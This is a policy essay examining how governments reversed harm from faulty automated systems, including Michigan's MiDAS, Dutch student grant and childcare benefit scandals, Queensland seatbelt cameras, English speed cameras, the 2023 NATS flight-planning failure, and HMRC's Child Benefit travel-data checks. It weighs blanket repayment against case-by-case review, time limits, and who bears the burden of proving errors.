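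Claimants sued in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court applied a time limit that restricted the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. A court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, and the State of Michigan promised payment by the end of March in *Class action settlement approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr (2024) explains in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that people who filed claims recovered more than the state had taken from them.

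Before the settlement, the agency had reviewed its fraud findings, overturned many of them and refunded money. But 4,999 people on the list of eligible claimants didn't file a settlement claim. Lawyers and the agency had already compiled their names and losses, so the state could have offered to pay them without a claim form.

### Ten thousand student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant. From 2012, DUO's software scored these students by age, type of education and distance from their parents' home, and staff used the scores to choose whom to investigate. Contractors then visited the chosen addresses. In June 2023, journalists reported that most of the students visited had a migration background, and the minister stopped the selection at once.

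Researchers later found that the software rated students with a non-European migration background as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then selected them for visits six times as often. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament from the education minister, Eppo Bruins, reports these figures and says he would cancel every fine and repayment demand that followed from the selection. He expected courts to reject the evidence from the visits, as one court had just done, because the selection had been discriminatory, and DUO had no other evidence. The reversal covered about 10,000 students and would cost €47 million, plus €14 million to carry out.

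DUO made its first repayments only in September 2025, even though it didn't have to decide which of these students had cheated. Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports that repayment was delayed because DUO had to build software and analyse all 10,000 files. Some students were behind on other debts to the agency, had already won part of an objection, or had moved without leaving an address. Students who get their larger grant back may also qualify retroactively for a 2023 energy payment, which DUO has to add. By June 2026 it had begun with the simpler files, and the ministry expects it to finish in 2028.

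Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) sets out the plan for damages. Students whom DUO penalised can accept €2,000 plus interest, and those it only visited can accept €500. DUO also visited up to 4,000 students in pilots between 2009 and 2012, and about 1,000 of them probably had their grants changed. It can't reliably identify the students from these pilots, so they will have to come forward themselves.

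### Childcare benefits, case by case

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was harder to undo because the families' cases didn't share a single fault. The tax authority used a risk model to help choose which applications to check, but officials demanded the money back, often a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of a group of families. In late 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, with an individual assessment to decide whether they would get more.

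About 69,500 parents had applied by the end of 2023, according to a progress report from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications service. A letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, shows that the recovery agency had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025. Government figures published by the Eerste Kamer (2026) show that about 60% of recognised victims received the €30,000 minimum and that the average was €40,400. At that average, total payments of just over €1.7 billion imply about 42,000 recipients.

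Many parents are also claiming for further losses. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a government progress report, describes one route for these claims, MijnHerstel, as having sped up after it opened the previous winter. Another route, run by a foundation, was handling about 300 cases a month in September 2026. It needed to handle at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 300 a month, the work would take until about mid-2029. Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that the government was expected to miss its target.

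Parents need their old files to show what they lost. In March 2026, the government was still reporting to parliament on handing over these files (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026).

### Why individual appeals miss a common fault

When Bruins announced the student-grant reversal, about 80 court cases were pending and 23 students had asked DUO to reopen a closed case. Together they made up about 1% of the 10,000 students. Others had appealed in earlier years, but a process that relied on people coming forward would still have missed most of the 10,000.

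Those earlier appeals didn't stop the selection either. DUO lost a quarter of its court cases, according to Punt's *Door DUO gediscrimineerde studenten krijgen schadevergoeding tot 2.000 euro* (2026). It rewrote its instructions for home visits several times after judges found fault with particular visits. But the cases were mostly about whether the evidence showed where one student lived, not why DUO had picked her address. The department running Robodebt also lost cases at the tribunal and kept averaging incomes.

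It is hard for officials handling individual appeals to notice that many errors share a cause. Suppose the loose match in Marsh's agency stops payments to 100 people, 20 of them appeal, and ten officials handle two appeals each. If the officials restore the payments and record only "wages corrected", nobody learns that one criterion caused all 20 errors. The agency could have officials record the cause of each error, and search the decision log for similar cases once the same cause has appeared three times.

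Appeals also put the work on people who didn't make the mistake. Ofqual at first expected schools to appeal against wrong grades. On 15 August 2020 it published rules for appeals based on mock exams and then retracted them, as the chair of the Education Committee recalled in a hearing published by UK Parliament. On 17 August, Taylor (2020) apologised in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* for the burden on teachers and the anxiety that appeals had caused students.

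Court cases can still force a reversal when judges examine the system itself. The court in Overijssel examined DUO's selection system in October 2024, after researchers had published evidence about it that no single student could have gathered. Michigan's claimants challenged the system there by suing as a group.

### Paying everyone or checking each case

An agency that cancels all the decisions will pay some people who weren't entitled to the money. Checking each case avoids this but takes time and money. Suppose an agency wrongly used a system to withhold £1,200 from each of 10,000 people, of whom 7,000 were entitled to it. Processing each case costs £100, whether or not it ends in a repayment. Checking whether one person was entitled to the money takes an official ten hours, at £50 an hour.

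| | Pay everyone | Check each case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processing | £1.0 million | £1.0 million |
| Checks | None | £5.0 million |
| Paid to people who were entitled | £8.4 million | £8.4 million |
| Paid to people who were not | £3.6 million | None |
| Total | £13.0 million | £14.4 million |

Paying everyone is cheaper here by £1.4 million, even though 3,000 people get money they weren't owed. Twenty officials working 1,600 hours a year would also need just over three years for the checks. In general, checking saves money only if

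cost of a check < share of people not entitled × amount at stake.

With these assumptions, checking each case costs less than paying everyone once the amount withheld exceeds about £1,670 per person. If the agency had withheld £10,000 from each person, paying everyone would give £30 million to people who weren't entitled to it, far more than the £5 million the checks would cost.

The table assumes that the checks are always right. If officials wrongly refused one in ten entitled people, 700 people would lose their £1,200 a second time. The agency's bill would fall by £840,000, so a budget that counts only spending would record these errors as savings. Careful assessments also lead to disputes. According to Officiële Bekendmakingen, 17% of parents objected to their childcare assessments after the Dutch government took steps to reduce objections, down from 24%.

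Blanket restoration can be slow and expensive. DUO budgeted €1,400 per student just to carry out its reversal. It has to work out more than a decade of grants, fines and debts, whereas Ofqual replaced one grade with another that it already had.

A government can combine the two methods by paying everyone a fixed sum and assessing larger losses individually. In the childcare scheme, the €30,000 is a minimum, so parents can ask for more without risking it. This protects people who can't prove their losses, but it also encourages everyone to ask for more, which probably lengthens the queue. In the student scheme, by contrast, a student who chooses an individual assessment permanently gives up the €2,000 and may end up with less. This will keep the queue short, partly by deterring students who have large losses but little documentation.

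Running the scheme will cost about half of the €80 million set aside for student damages. If everyone DUO can identify accepted the fixed offer, the payments would total €26 million before interest. Some students doubt that DUO can judge claims against itself objectively. The ministry is keeping the work at DUO because DUO already handles the repayments. The ministry has also reserved €4 million for independent legal help.

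### The case for leaving old decisions closed

Time limits on appeals let an agency plan its budget and spare it from arguing about facts that nobody can check any more. They can also protect claimants, since someone who received a benefit ten years ago needs to know the matter is settled. If a government reopened old decisions whenever a court changed its view of the law, it would have less time for current claims.

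Under Dutch law, a decision is in principle final once the deadline for challenging it has passed or the appeals have failed. DUO must reconsider it only if a student brings new facts or circumstances. Bruins thought the research exposing discrimination met this condition, and he went further by reopening cases without waiting for requests. He reasoned, among other things, that the state had violated a fundamental right and ignored earlier warnings, that every case had the same legal flaw, and that nobody could now establish who had really been living away from home. Few of these reasons would apply to an ordinary mistake in one student's file, so reopening these cases doesn't threaten finality in general.

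Paying people who broke the rules is harder to defend. Two Dutch MPs, Diederik Boomsma and Annette Raijer, asked whether students who had committed fraud would also get damages. The education minister, Rianne Letschert, confirmed that they would, because the state had selected them unlawfully too, according to Hart van Nederland's *DUO moet studenten compenseren*. Past conduct may still count against a student in an individual assessment, so those who cheated have good reason to take the fixed offer.

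The sums are larger in the childcare scheme. In July 2026, press reports of possible overcompensation led to questions in parliament. The junior finance minister accepted that the questions were justified in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). When asked how often compensation had exceeded the real damage, the government had given the average payment and the share of parents who received the minimum, neither of which measures how much the parents had lost.

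The argument for finality is weakest when people couldn't have known they had grounds to appeal. Michigan's time limit excluded most of the people MiDAS had wrongly accused, including those accused first. A legislature could start the time limit on the day the agency tells people about the fault. Cases would still close eventually, and the agency would gain nothing by keeping quiet.

### Harm that repayment doesn't undo

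Since 2005, Dutch courts have removed more than 3,500 children from parents who had fallen into financial trouble after wrongful fraud accusations and repayment demands. About 5% have returned, according to an estimate in EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*. One girl, Nora, went into foster care at three months old and was away for 11 years and 9 months. The figures don't show how many of the removals the scandal caused. Families had hoped a state commission would examine each file, but for now it plans only a general judgment.

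*Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the opinionated news site De Dagelijkse Standaard, describes a judgment of 25 November 2026 that shows how a repayment demand can affect the rest of a family's finances. The tax authority reclaimed, set off or withheld more than €200,000 in childcare benefit from a mother of three, some of it justifiably. It also took money from her housing and healthcare benefits. From 2017 until 2022, a seizure of her wages left her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She said she had lost her home twice, which the state did not dispute. She eventually received €197,092 and said all of it went on debts.

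The District Court of The Hague held the state liable to her children as well, because the state could have foreseen the damage to the whole family and took too little account of them. The court called the case exceptional, so other children can't simply rely on the ruling. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti put questions about it to the government on 3 December (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

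Much of this harm came from how the state collected the debt. An agency could therefore ask the person first, and not impose penalties, seize wages or deduct money from other benefits until the person has had a chance to reply and an official has decided any challenge. If it has to act sooner, it could withhold part of a payment for a fixed time, then automatically resume paying in full.

The earlier comparison for Marsh's agency covered only money. Acting first withholds £3.98 million a month from eligible people, while asking first pays £1.8 million to ineligible ones. Suppose the agency later recovers half of that £1.8 million, and one in 50 of the 9,950 eligible people would lose their home after a missed payment. Asking first would then cost the public £900,000 and prevent 199 evictions, or about £4,500 per eviction prevented. Acting first is easier to justify when the claimant may not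 exist, as with a batch of claims under invented names, because there may be no household waiting for the money.

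## Transport penalties, licences and traffic control

Road cameras record too many offences for officials to speak to each driver before deciding, so most drivers learn of a penalty when it arrives. In the Australian state of Queensland, cameras photograph vehicles, and image-recognition software looks for drivers holding phones and people wearing seatbelts incorrectly or not at all. The table follows one penalty through the system, as described in the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) and a legal study, *Harnessing AI* (Brown and Raj, 2026).

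| Step | Who does it | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph the vehicle and flag a possible offence | Cameras and software belonging to the vendor, Acusensus | Glare hides a seatbelt |
| Check the flagged image | The vendor's staff | They misjudge an unclear image |
| Decide whether to issue a fine | Two officials at the Queensland Revenue Office | They see the same unclear image |
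| Send a notice to the vehicle's registered owner | The revenue office | The owner was not driving and has to name the person who was |
| Add demerit points to the licence | The Department of Transport and Main Roads | The software applies the wrong rule |

In 2024 the software made 208.4 million assessments and sent 2.7 million of them to the vendor's staff. The staff passed about 137,000 to the revenue office, which issued about 114,000 fines. About 96% of the software's flags led to no fine, but this does drivers little harm because a flag only sends a photograph to a person for review. The officials also rejected about one in six of the cases that the vendor's staff had approved, so they were not simply approving everything they received. This kind of review also needs few staff, since five full-time employees could check 2.7 million images a year at ten seconds each.

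### Queensland's doubled points

The reviewers decide whether the photograph shows an offence. They don't check the points that follow, and that is where Queensland's system went wrong.

A driver who commits a second seatbelt offence within a year can receive double points. If the offence is failing to make a passenger wear a seatbelt, the law doubles the points only when the passenger is under 16. Police who stopped a car could find out the passenger's age, but the cameras could not. From 1 November 2021, the system doubled the points anyway. Each offence carries four points, so two offences should have left a driver with eight, but the fault raised the total to 12. A driver with a full Queensland licence faces suspension or a year on good behaviour at 12 points.

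The department found the fault after 22 months by analysing the offences that the system had issued. Mark Bailey, the transport minister, announced it on 8 September 2023. According to Bailey's *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023), it affected 1,842 people. Of these, 121 were serving a suspension and 505 had already served one, which together make up the 626 wrongly suspended licences reported in AAP's *Camera glitch leaves drivers incorrectly suspended*. Another 632 were on good-behaviour periods. Bailey said that the offences and fines were correct and only the points were wrong, so some headlines, such as Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers*, misdescribed the error.

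Four days later, Bailey told Parliament in *Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023) that officials had contacted or tried to contact all 121 drivers who were still suspended. The department had the legal power to correct the records but was still writing and testing a procedure to do it. It planned to deal with currently suspended drivers first, then everyone else, and it appointed an outside firm to review the programme.

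In the meantime the department told suspended drivers not to drive until it had reviewed their individual circumstances. It had some reason for caution, because a driver might also have points from other offences. But it could have subtracted the extra points and checked whether each driver was still over the limit. The 505 people who had already served their suspensions could have their records corrected, but they could not recover the months they had spent without a licence.

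### England's variable speed limits

On some English motorways and A-roads, electronic signs change the speed limit to suit the traffic, and the speed cameras have to switch to the new limit at the same time. National Highways, which runs these roads, found that some cameras switched slightly late. *Faulty Cameras Could See Thousands of Drivers Reprieved* (2025), an article by the law firm Winn Solicitors, puts the delay at ten seconds. If a sign changes from 50 to 60 mph and the camera applies the old limit for another ten seconds, it will record a driver who passes at 58 mph in that time as speeding, even though she is obeying the sign.

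The fault was discovered because a driver challenged a speeding offence on the M5. Simon Lightwood, the roads minister, described what followed in a December 2025 statement to Parliament, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*. National Highways reported the M5 fault to the Department for Transport on 10 September and told ministers on 13 October that the problem was national. On 17 October, it had its camera supplier stop sending variable-speed data to the police.

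National Highways counted about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of about 6 million on the affected cameras, or 0.04%. A small random sample would probably have missed errors this rare. To find them, an auditor would have needed to choose activations from just after a limit changed and compare the sign's log with the camera's. The photograph alone would not have shown the error, because the camera could measure the car's speed correctly and still apply the wrong limit.

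The government promised to refund wrongly issued fines, remove the points and correct any wrongful prosecutions. Its guidance page, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, states that drivers need take no action because anyone affected will be contacted. This should reach people who never suspected an error. The National Police Chiefs' Council went further and told the affected forces to cancel cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. That ended tens of thousands of speed awareness courses and thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. Most of those drivers had probably been speeding, since there were only 2,650 wrong activations in more than four years. The police accepted letting them off in order to halt the cases quickly, much as an agency accepts some undue refunds when it repays everyone in bulk.

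The public heard nothing until mid-December, two months after the data transfer stopped. Lightwood said that ministers had waited for an approved repair because an earlier announcement might have undermined confidence in enforcement and changed how people drove. That risk was real, since some drivers would have sped past cameras they believed to be off. But a driver who had lost her licence over a false reading would have been unable to drive for those two months. Officials could have traced the suspended drivers and written to them privately before telling the public.

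### Who has to prove the mistake

The M5 driver's challenge exposed a national fault, but the law can make such challenges expensive. Queensland's courts presume that a detection camera was working correctly, much as English courts do with computers, and the driver must rebut that presumption. Brown and Raj report that prosecutors may respond to a challenge by bringing in the vendor's engineers from Melbourne, at a cost of A$8,000 to A$12,000, which the driver may have to pay if she loses.

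The fine they discuss is A$1,251. Even if the engineers cost only A$8,000, and leaving aside points, legal fees and time off work, contesting the fine makes financial sense only if

chance of losing × (A$1,251 + A$8,000) < A$1,251.

A driver would need a better than 86% chance of winning to make contesting the penalty worthwhile, so an innocent driver with an unclear photograph might reasonably pay instead. Brown and Raj add that the many guilty outcomes then help the department claim that the system is accurate.

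They found no published error rates for the Queensland system. They argue that bright sunlight, clothing and the camera's angle can hide a passenger's belt, and that reviewers who can't see it over the shoulder assume it is under the arm. Part of their evidence is poor images that people posted on social media. Drivers with clear photographs of an offence have little reason to post them, so these images show that bad photographs sometimes lead to fines, but not how often.

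The transport department audits the software every week by comparing its results with human assessments. If both misread the same overexposed photograph, the audit will record the software's result as correct. The department could test the software better by sending volunteers past the cameras with their belts in known positions, including in glare and at night. Technicians already check speed cameras in a similar way, using vehicles travelling at known speeds.

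John Gass of Massachusetts sued after receiving a letter in the spring of 2011 that revoked his driving licence. The state had searched its licence photographs with facial recognition software to find people using false identities, and the software had flagged Gass because he resembled another driver. According to Popular Science's *Anti-Fraud Facial Recognition System Revokes the Wrong Person's License* (2011), he won a hearing and proved his identity within a couple of weeks. Reason's *Evil Twin* reports that this took ten days and several trips to government offices, and that at least 34 states used such systems.

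Massachusetts had about 4.5 million drivers, whose photographs make about 10 trillion possible pairs. If the software wrongly matched just one pair in a billion, comparing them all would still produce about 10,000 false matches. A match is therefore a reason to check someone's file, but poor evidence of fraud. The state nevertheless acted on the match before checking it, and left Gass to prove his identity.

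The state has a good reason to look for duplicate licences, because a banned driver can use a second one to stay on the road. But Gass had gone years without a ticket, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he was an urgent danger. An official could have compared the two drivers' records, then given Gass two weeks to bring in his documents before revoking his licence. Slashdot's *Facial Recognition Gone Wrong*, which summarises a newspaper report, mentions that the system led to more than 1,000 police investigations in a year, though many of those may have found real fraud.

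### A right to pause the traffic lights

A pedestrian has nothing to appeal against when software keeps her waiting at a crossing, unlike a driver who receives a penalty. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a way for cities to interrupt software that controls traffic signals, electricity supply or the heating of public buildings. Three bodies could pause the software, for different lengths of time.

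| Who may pause the software | Longest pause | When they may do it | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The engineer on duty | 4 hours | There is an immediate risk to safety or to the system | Log the pause and have it reviewed |
| A municipal controller | 72 hours | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service crosses a limit set in advance | Cite the measure and publish a notice |
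| A civic board that includes community representatives | 30 days | The harm is material, persistent or systemic | Require a plan to reduce the harm and publish a notice |

Residents could request a pause but not impose one. The engineer could act before all the evidence was available, while the other two would have to show that a measure had crossed its limit. One measure compares the harm to a vulnerable group with the harm to everyone else. If people who depend on medical equipment lose 6% of the electricity they need and others lose 4%, the ratio is 1.5, above Mushkani's suggested limit of 1.2. He leaves the actual limits to local debate.

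Pausing the software would always activate a fallback that the city had already tested. For traffic signals, the fallback is a fixed timetable that gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle and gives buses priority on certain routes.

Mushkani simulated the signals on a grid of 16 junctions. The normal software tried to move as much traffic as possible, and the fallback took over when the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites passed 60 seconds or buses became too irregular. The median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the mean vehicle delay rose by 6.0 seconds, from 48.2 to 54.2. The mean pedestrian wait fell by 48.2 seconds, so if each vehicle carries one person, total waiting time falls as long as there is at least one pedestrian for every eight vehicles.

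All the data were synthetic, and Mushkani presents the results as estimates of relative effects, not forecasts for any city. The simulation switched to the fallback when a number crossed a limit, so it tested the fallback more than the right to invoke it. It can't show whether a controller would use that power wisely or whether a board would agree in time. The results suggest that the normal software had the wrong goal. If pedestrians do that much better under the fallback, the city should change the software before the 30 days run out, or the long waits will return.

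### The flight-planning failure of August 2023

A fallback needs to be tested for whether it can handle the workload, as well as for safety. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how the software that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control stopped itself, as its designers had intended, on 28 August 2023, a busy bank holiday.

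An airline had filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software had to find where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point, then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because a European system had added them later. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave the UK long before it arrived, and the software shut down to avoid sending false data to controllers. A backup took over, ran the same program on the same plan, and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

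Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand at seven terminals. They could process about 60 an hour, whereas the software typically handled 700 to 800 at busy times. Four hours of stored data gave them some time, but updating flights already in the air took much of their effort. The authorities limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and had reduced the limit to 30 by 13:00. The software was running again at 14:32, and the last limits ended at 18:03. The failure caused no reported safety incidents, but it disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million.

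An engineer's pause under Mushkani's scheme would have expired at 12:32, two hours before the repair. More important, an official will hesitate to stop a system, even when she suspects a fault, if she knows that stopping it will cut capacity by more than 90%. A city or agency should therefore test its fallback on its busiest day and publish how much of the normal work the fallback can handle.

NATS, the air traffic control company, estimated that reaching 80% of the software's capacity by hand would require about 200 extra staff and £10.75 million a year. These staff would not have prevented the whole loss from the failure. Even if they had, such a failure would need to happen at least once every seven to nine years to justify their cost. The software had been running for almost five years when it failed, but one failure is little basis for a forecast, and engineers have since fixed the fault.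 NATS also warned that so much manual entry would introduce dangerous errors. The review panel agreed that a full manual substitute wasn't justified, though it asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

A faster repair would have made the failure much less costly. According to an internal NATS investigation, the log did not show which flight plan was responsible, and staff waited more than four hours to call the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft. The company estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes. If staff had called at 09:30 and the company had found the solution as quickly, controllers might have had working software before the stored data ran out.

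### Dividing the fault

Several organisations share the work in each of these systems, so each can blame another when something goes wrong. In England, a supplier provides the camera service, National Highways runs the roads and signs, the police pursue the drivers, and the Home Office has to approve the repair. Lightwood promised an independent investigation and said the problem began when the cameras were upgraded, but he did not say in his statement which organisation had made the mistake.

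The flight-planning review could be more precise about responsibility because NATS, the buyer, had specified in writing that the software must handle duplicate codes. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left that logic out, and NATS did not catch the omission in acceptance testing. The airlines, which caused neither mistake, lost about £65 million.

A driver shouldn't have to work out who was responsible for an error before she gets her money or her licence back. The body that imposed the penalty could correct it at once and then recover the cost from whoever caused the fault. Police forces that can't inspect the timing of a motorway sign could refuse to act on a camera reading unless the operator also supplied the sign's record for that moment. This would give the operator a reason to keep the camera and the sign synchronised. The licensing body would still have to correct its own records,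 because a refund doesn't remove the points from a licence.

All three faults arose where one part of a system met another. The English cameras fell out of step with the signs, Queensland's software attached the wrong points to a correctly recorded offence, and the flight software misread a route that a European system had expanded. Queensland's contract sets accuracy targets for which photographs go to human review, and the vendor could have met them all while drivers lost their licences. Assigning blame afterwards won't find the next fault, so somebody has to test the whole chain. Before launch, Queensland's department could have put an invented second offence with a 30-year-old passenger through every step and seen eight points appear on the licence where the law allowed four.

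## Border checks and the use of travel records

HMRC's Child Benefit checks also joined two systems, because they compared its benefit claims with the Home Office's records of people's flights.

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. A parent who claims for a newborn may not hear from HMRC again until the child is 16, so a family that emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving payments for years. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC first estimated that this cost £10 million to £30 million a year. In 2021, HMRC began talks with the Home Office about using travel data to find these families.

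The data came mainly from the passenger details that airlines send before a flight, which include people who never board. The UK doesn't collect border-control data on people leaving, and its data on people arriving aren't on the systems the Home Office uses to share data, so the Home Office also had to use airlines' passenger details to work out who had returned. At first it checked only flights, so a family that flew to Spain and came home by ferry seemed to have stayed there.

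The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes two cases. A Belfast mother flew to Italy in May 2025 and returned through Dublin. The UK has no passport checks on the Irish land border, so the Home Office had no record of her return. Simon Pilbrow took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew both ways through Heathrow, but HMRC told him two years later that it had no record of his return. Another family never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

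### The employment check that HMRC dropped

HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office identified those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced compliance staff then looked for each of these people in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show wages taxed through an employer. If someone was still working in the UK, HMRC left the claim alone. Otherwise it suspended the payments and opened an enquiry.

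This check takes some judgment, because a pension or a company director's salary can appear in the PAYE records of someone who lives abroad. HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the full rollout too, but they weren't available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. At a workshop in May 2025, officials decided the check was too complicated for the new staff and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after the payments had stopped. No single senior official was responsible for the project, and nobody formally assessed the risk of the change. The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* reports that HMRC had assessed the risk of wrongly stopping payments as "remote" and "tolerable" before launch.

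Keeping the check would have cost little. If it took 15 minutes per person, checking all 23,794 people whose payments HMRC suspended would have taken about 5,950 hours, or less than a year's work for four officials. HMRC later estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million.

HMRC told the auditors that it did not automate these decisions and that staff suspended each payment manually. The first rollout therefore included the human decision that many people ask for before payments stop, but HMRC still suspended payments to more than 14,000 eligible families. The staff had little chance of catching the errors because HMRC had removed the one routine check that could have contradicted the travel data.

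HMRC also suspended payments partly to get claimants to reply. An internal report quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* listed "prompting customers to contact us" as one benefit of suspending first. HMRC could have prompted them by letter or telephone without stopping their payments.

The rollout grew from a few hundred enquiries a week in August 2025 to several thousand a week in October. By mid-October, calls from claimants and MPs had alerted HMRC to the problem. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than a fifth of the total, and didn't stop opening new ones until the end of the month.

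### Comparing the pilot with the rollout

The auditors compared the two stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those it cleared through PAYE.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel data searched | Previous 12 months | Previous five years |
| PAYE check | Before an enquiry | In a simpler form, after payments had stopped |
| Questions on the first form | 14 | 73 for people who had flown to the European Economic Area, 18 for others |
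| Proof by telephone alone | No | Yes, from around the end of October 2025 |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided in April 2026 | None | 628 (3%) |

The fall from 54% to 38% does not by itself show that the travel data had become less reliable. The telephone option and the simpler PAYE check both favoured claimants, so some people who had moved abroad may have kept their benefit. But searching five years of travel instead of one probably brought in more old trips like Pilbrow's, and some that parents took before their children were born. HMRC hadn't planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. To separate these effects, it could fully investigate a random sample of the people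 it cleared by telephone.

The label "confirmed ineligible" also overstates what HMRC had established, because HMRC ended the claims of people who didn't reply. The number of people it had found ineligible rose from about 1,000 at the end of December 2025 to 9,600 at the end of February 2026. In January 2026, HMRC's chief executive told MPs that the people whose cases were still open had not answered its calls or letters. Not replying is some evidence that a family has emigrated, since a letter to its old address would not reach it. But a parent who is ill or has moved within the UK may not reply either. In the pilot, about 14% of the people first found ineligible later won on appeal, according to The Detail.

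The pilot might have revealed the problem in Northern Ireland. Of the 826 claimants there in the first rollout, 744 (90%) were eligible, according to final figures from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026). Another HMRC official told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to show a problem (*Oral evidence*, 2026). But 140 cases are enough to notice an error that large. About 64 of them would have been eligible at the pilot's overall rate, compared with about 126 at the rollout's Northern Ireland rate. The PAYE check would have cleared some of these people before anyone contacted them, but HMRC could still have seen the difference by sorting its results by region.

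### The 17,048 legitimate claims reported to MPs

MPs received several different counts of how many eligible families had lost payments. John-Paul Marks told the Treasury Committee in January 2026 that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 eligible claims by the end of December, about 71% of the total, but that figure was wrong. The auditors' total in June was 14,156.

| Count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
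| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025, as reported to MPs in January | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,600 |
| December 2025, as HMRC later corrected it | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| April 2026, by the National Audit Office | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026, by HMRC | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

HMRC had counted cases that it assessed at the start but never opened as enquiries, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of HMRC's March letter to the committee. These cases added about 4,250 people to the eligible total, while the number of open enquiries was about 4,400 too low. As HMRC closed the enquiries it had opened, the corrected eligible total rose from 12,800 to 14,400 but never reached 17,048.

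The auditors' figure for ineligible claims also differs from HMRC's April figure of about 9,500. Most of the gap comes from 507 people whom HMRC had found ineligible but whose cases it reopened when they asked for a reconsideration. The auditors counted them as undecided, whereas HMRC's total appears to include them as ineligible.

Some news reports gave a lower number of families. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, reported more than 8,000, which matches the auditors' 8,829 but leaves out the 5,327 people whose payments HMRC had also suspended and who were cleared by the later PAYE check. Among closed cases in the July figures, about 61% of the people whose payments HMRC had stopped were entitled to them.

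Because of the wrong count, Parliament was overseeing the scheme with unreliable figures. In January MPs had reason to think that HMRC had resolved three-quarters of the cases, when it had closed fewer than three in five. The error did not change anyone's payment.

### Repayment and compensation

HMRC ran its PAYE check on the open enquiries and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It let other claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, gave everyone four more weeks to reply, apologised and backdated the payments. The reversal was faster than most described earlier because HMRC already had a list of everyone affected and could use its own records to clear many of them.

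HMRC finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible claims by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. The other 7%, or about 1,000 families, had no final answer until at least two months after their payments stopped. At 2026-27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so eight weeks without payment would leave it about £360 short. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment.

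By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about one in 280 of the eligible families. The average payment was about £63. HMRC cited the low total as a sign of how claimants had experienced the scheme, but it paid only those who could show financial loss or distress. The total doesn't include parents who borrowed money for a few weeks and never complained.

### The second rollout and the promised savings

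HMRC resumed its enquiries in March 2026, opening 50 a week. It now checks PAYE records before it contacts claimants, and asks them for evidence before it stops any payment. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. The first form has 15 questions and lets people state that they did not travel as planned. Claimants need two kinds of evidence instead of four, and can send it online.

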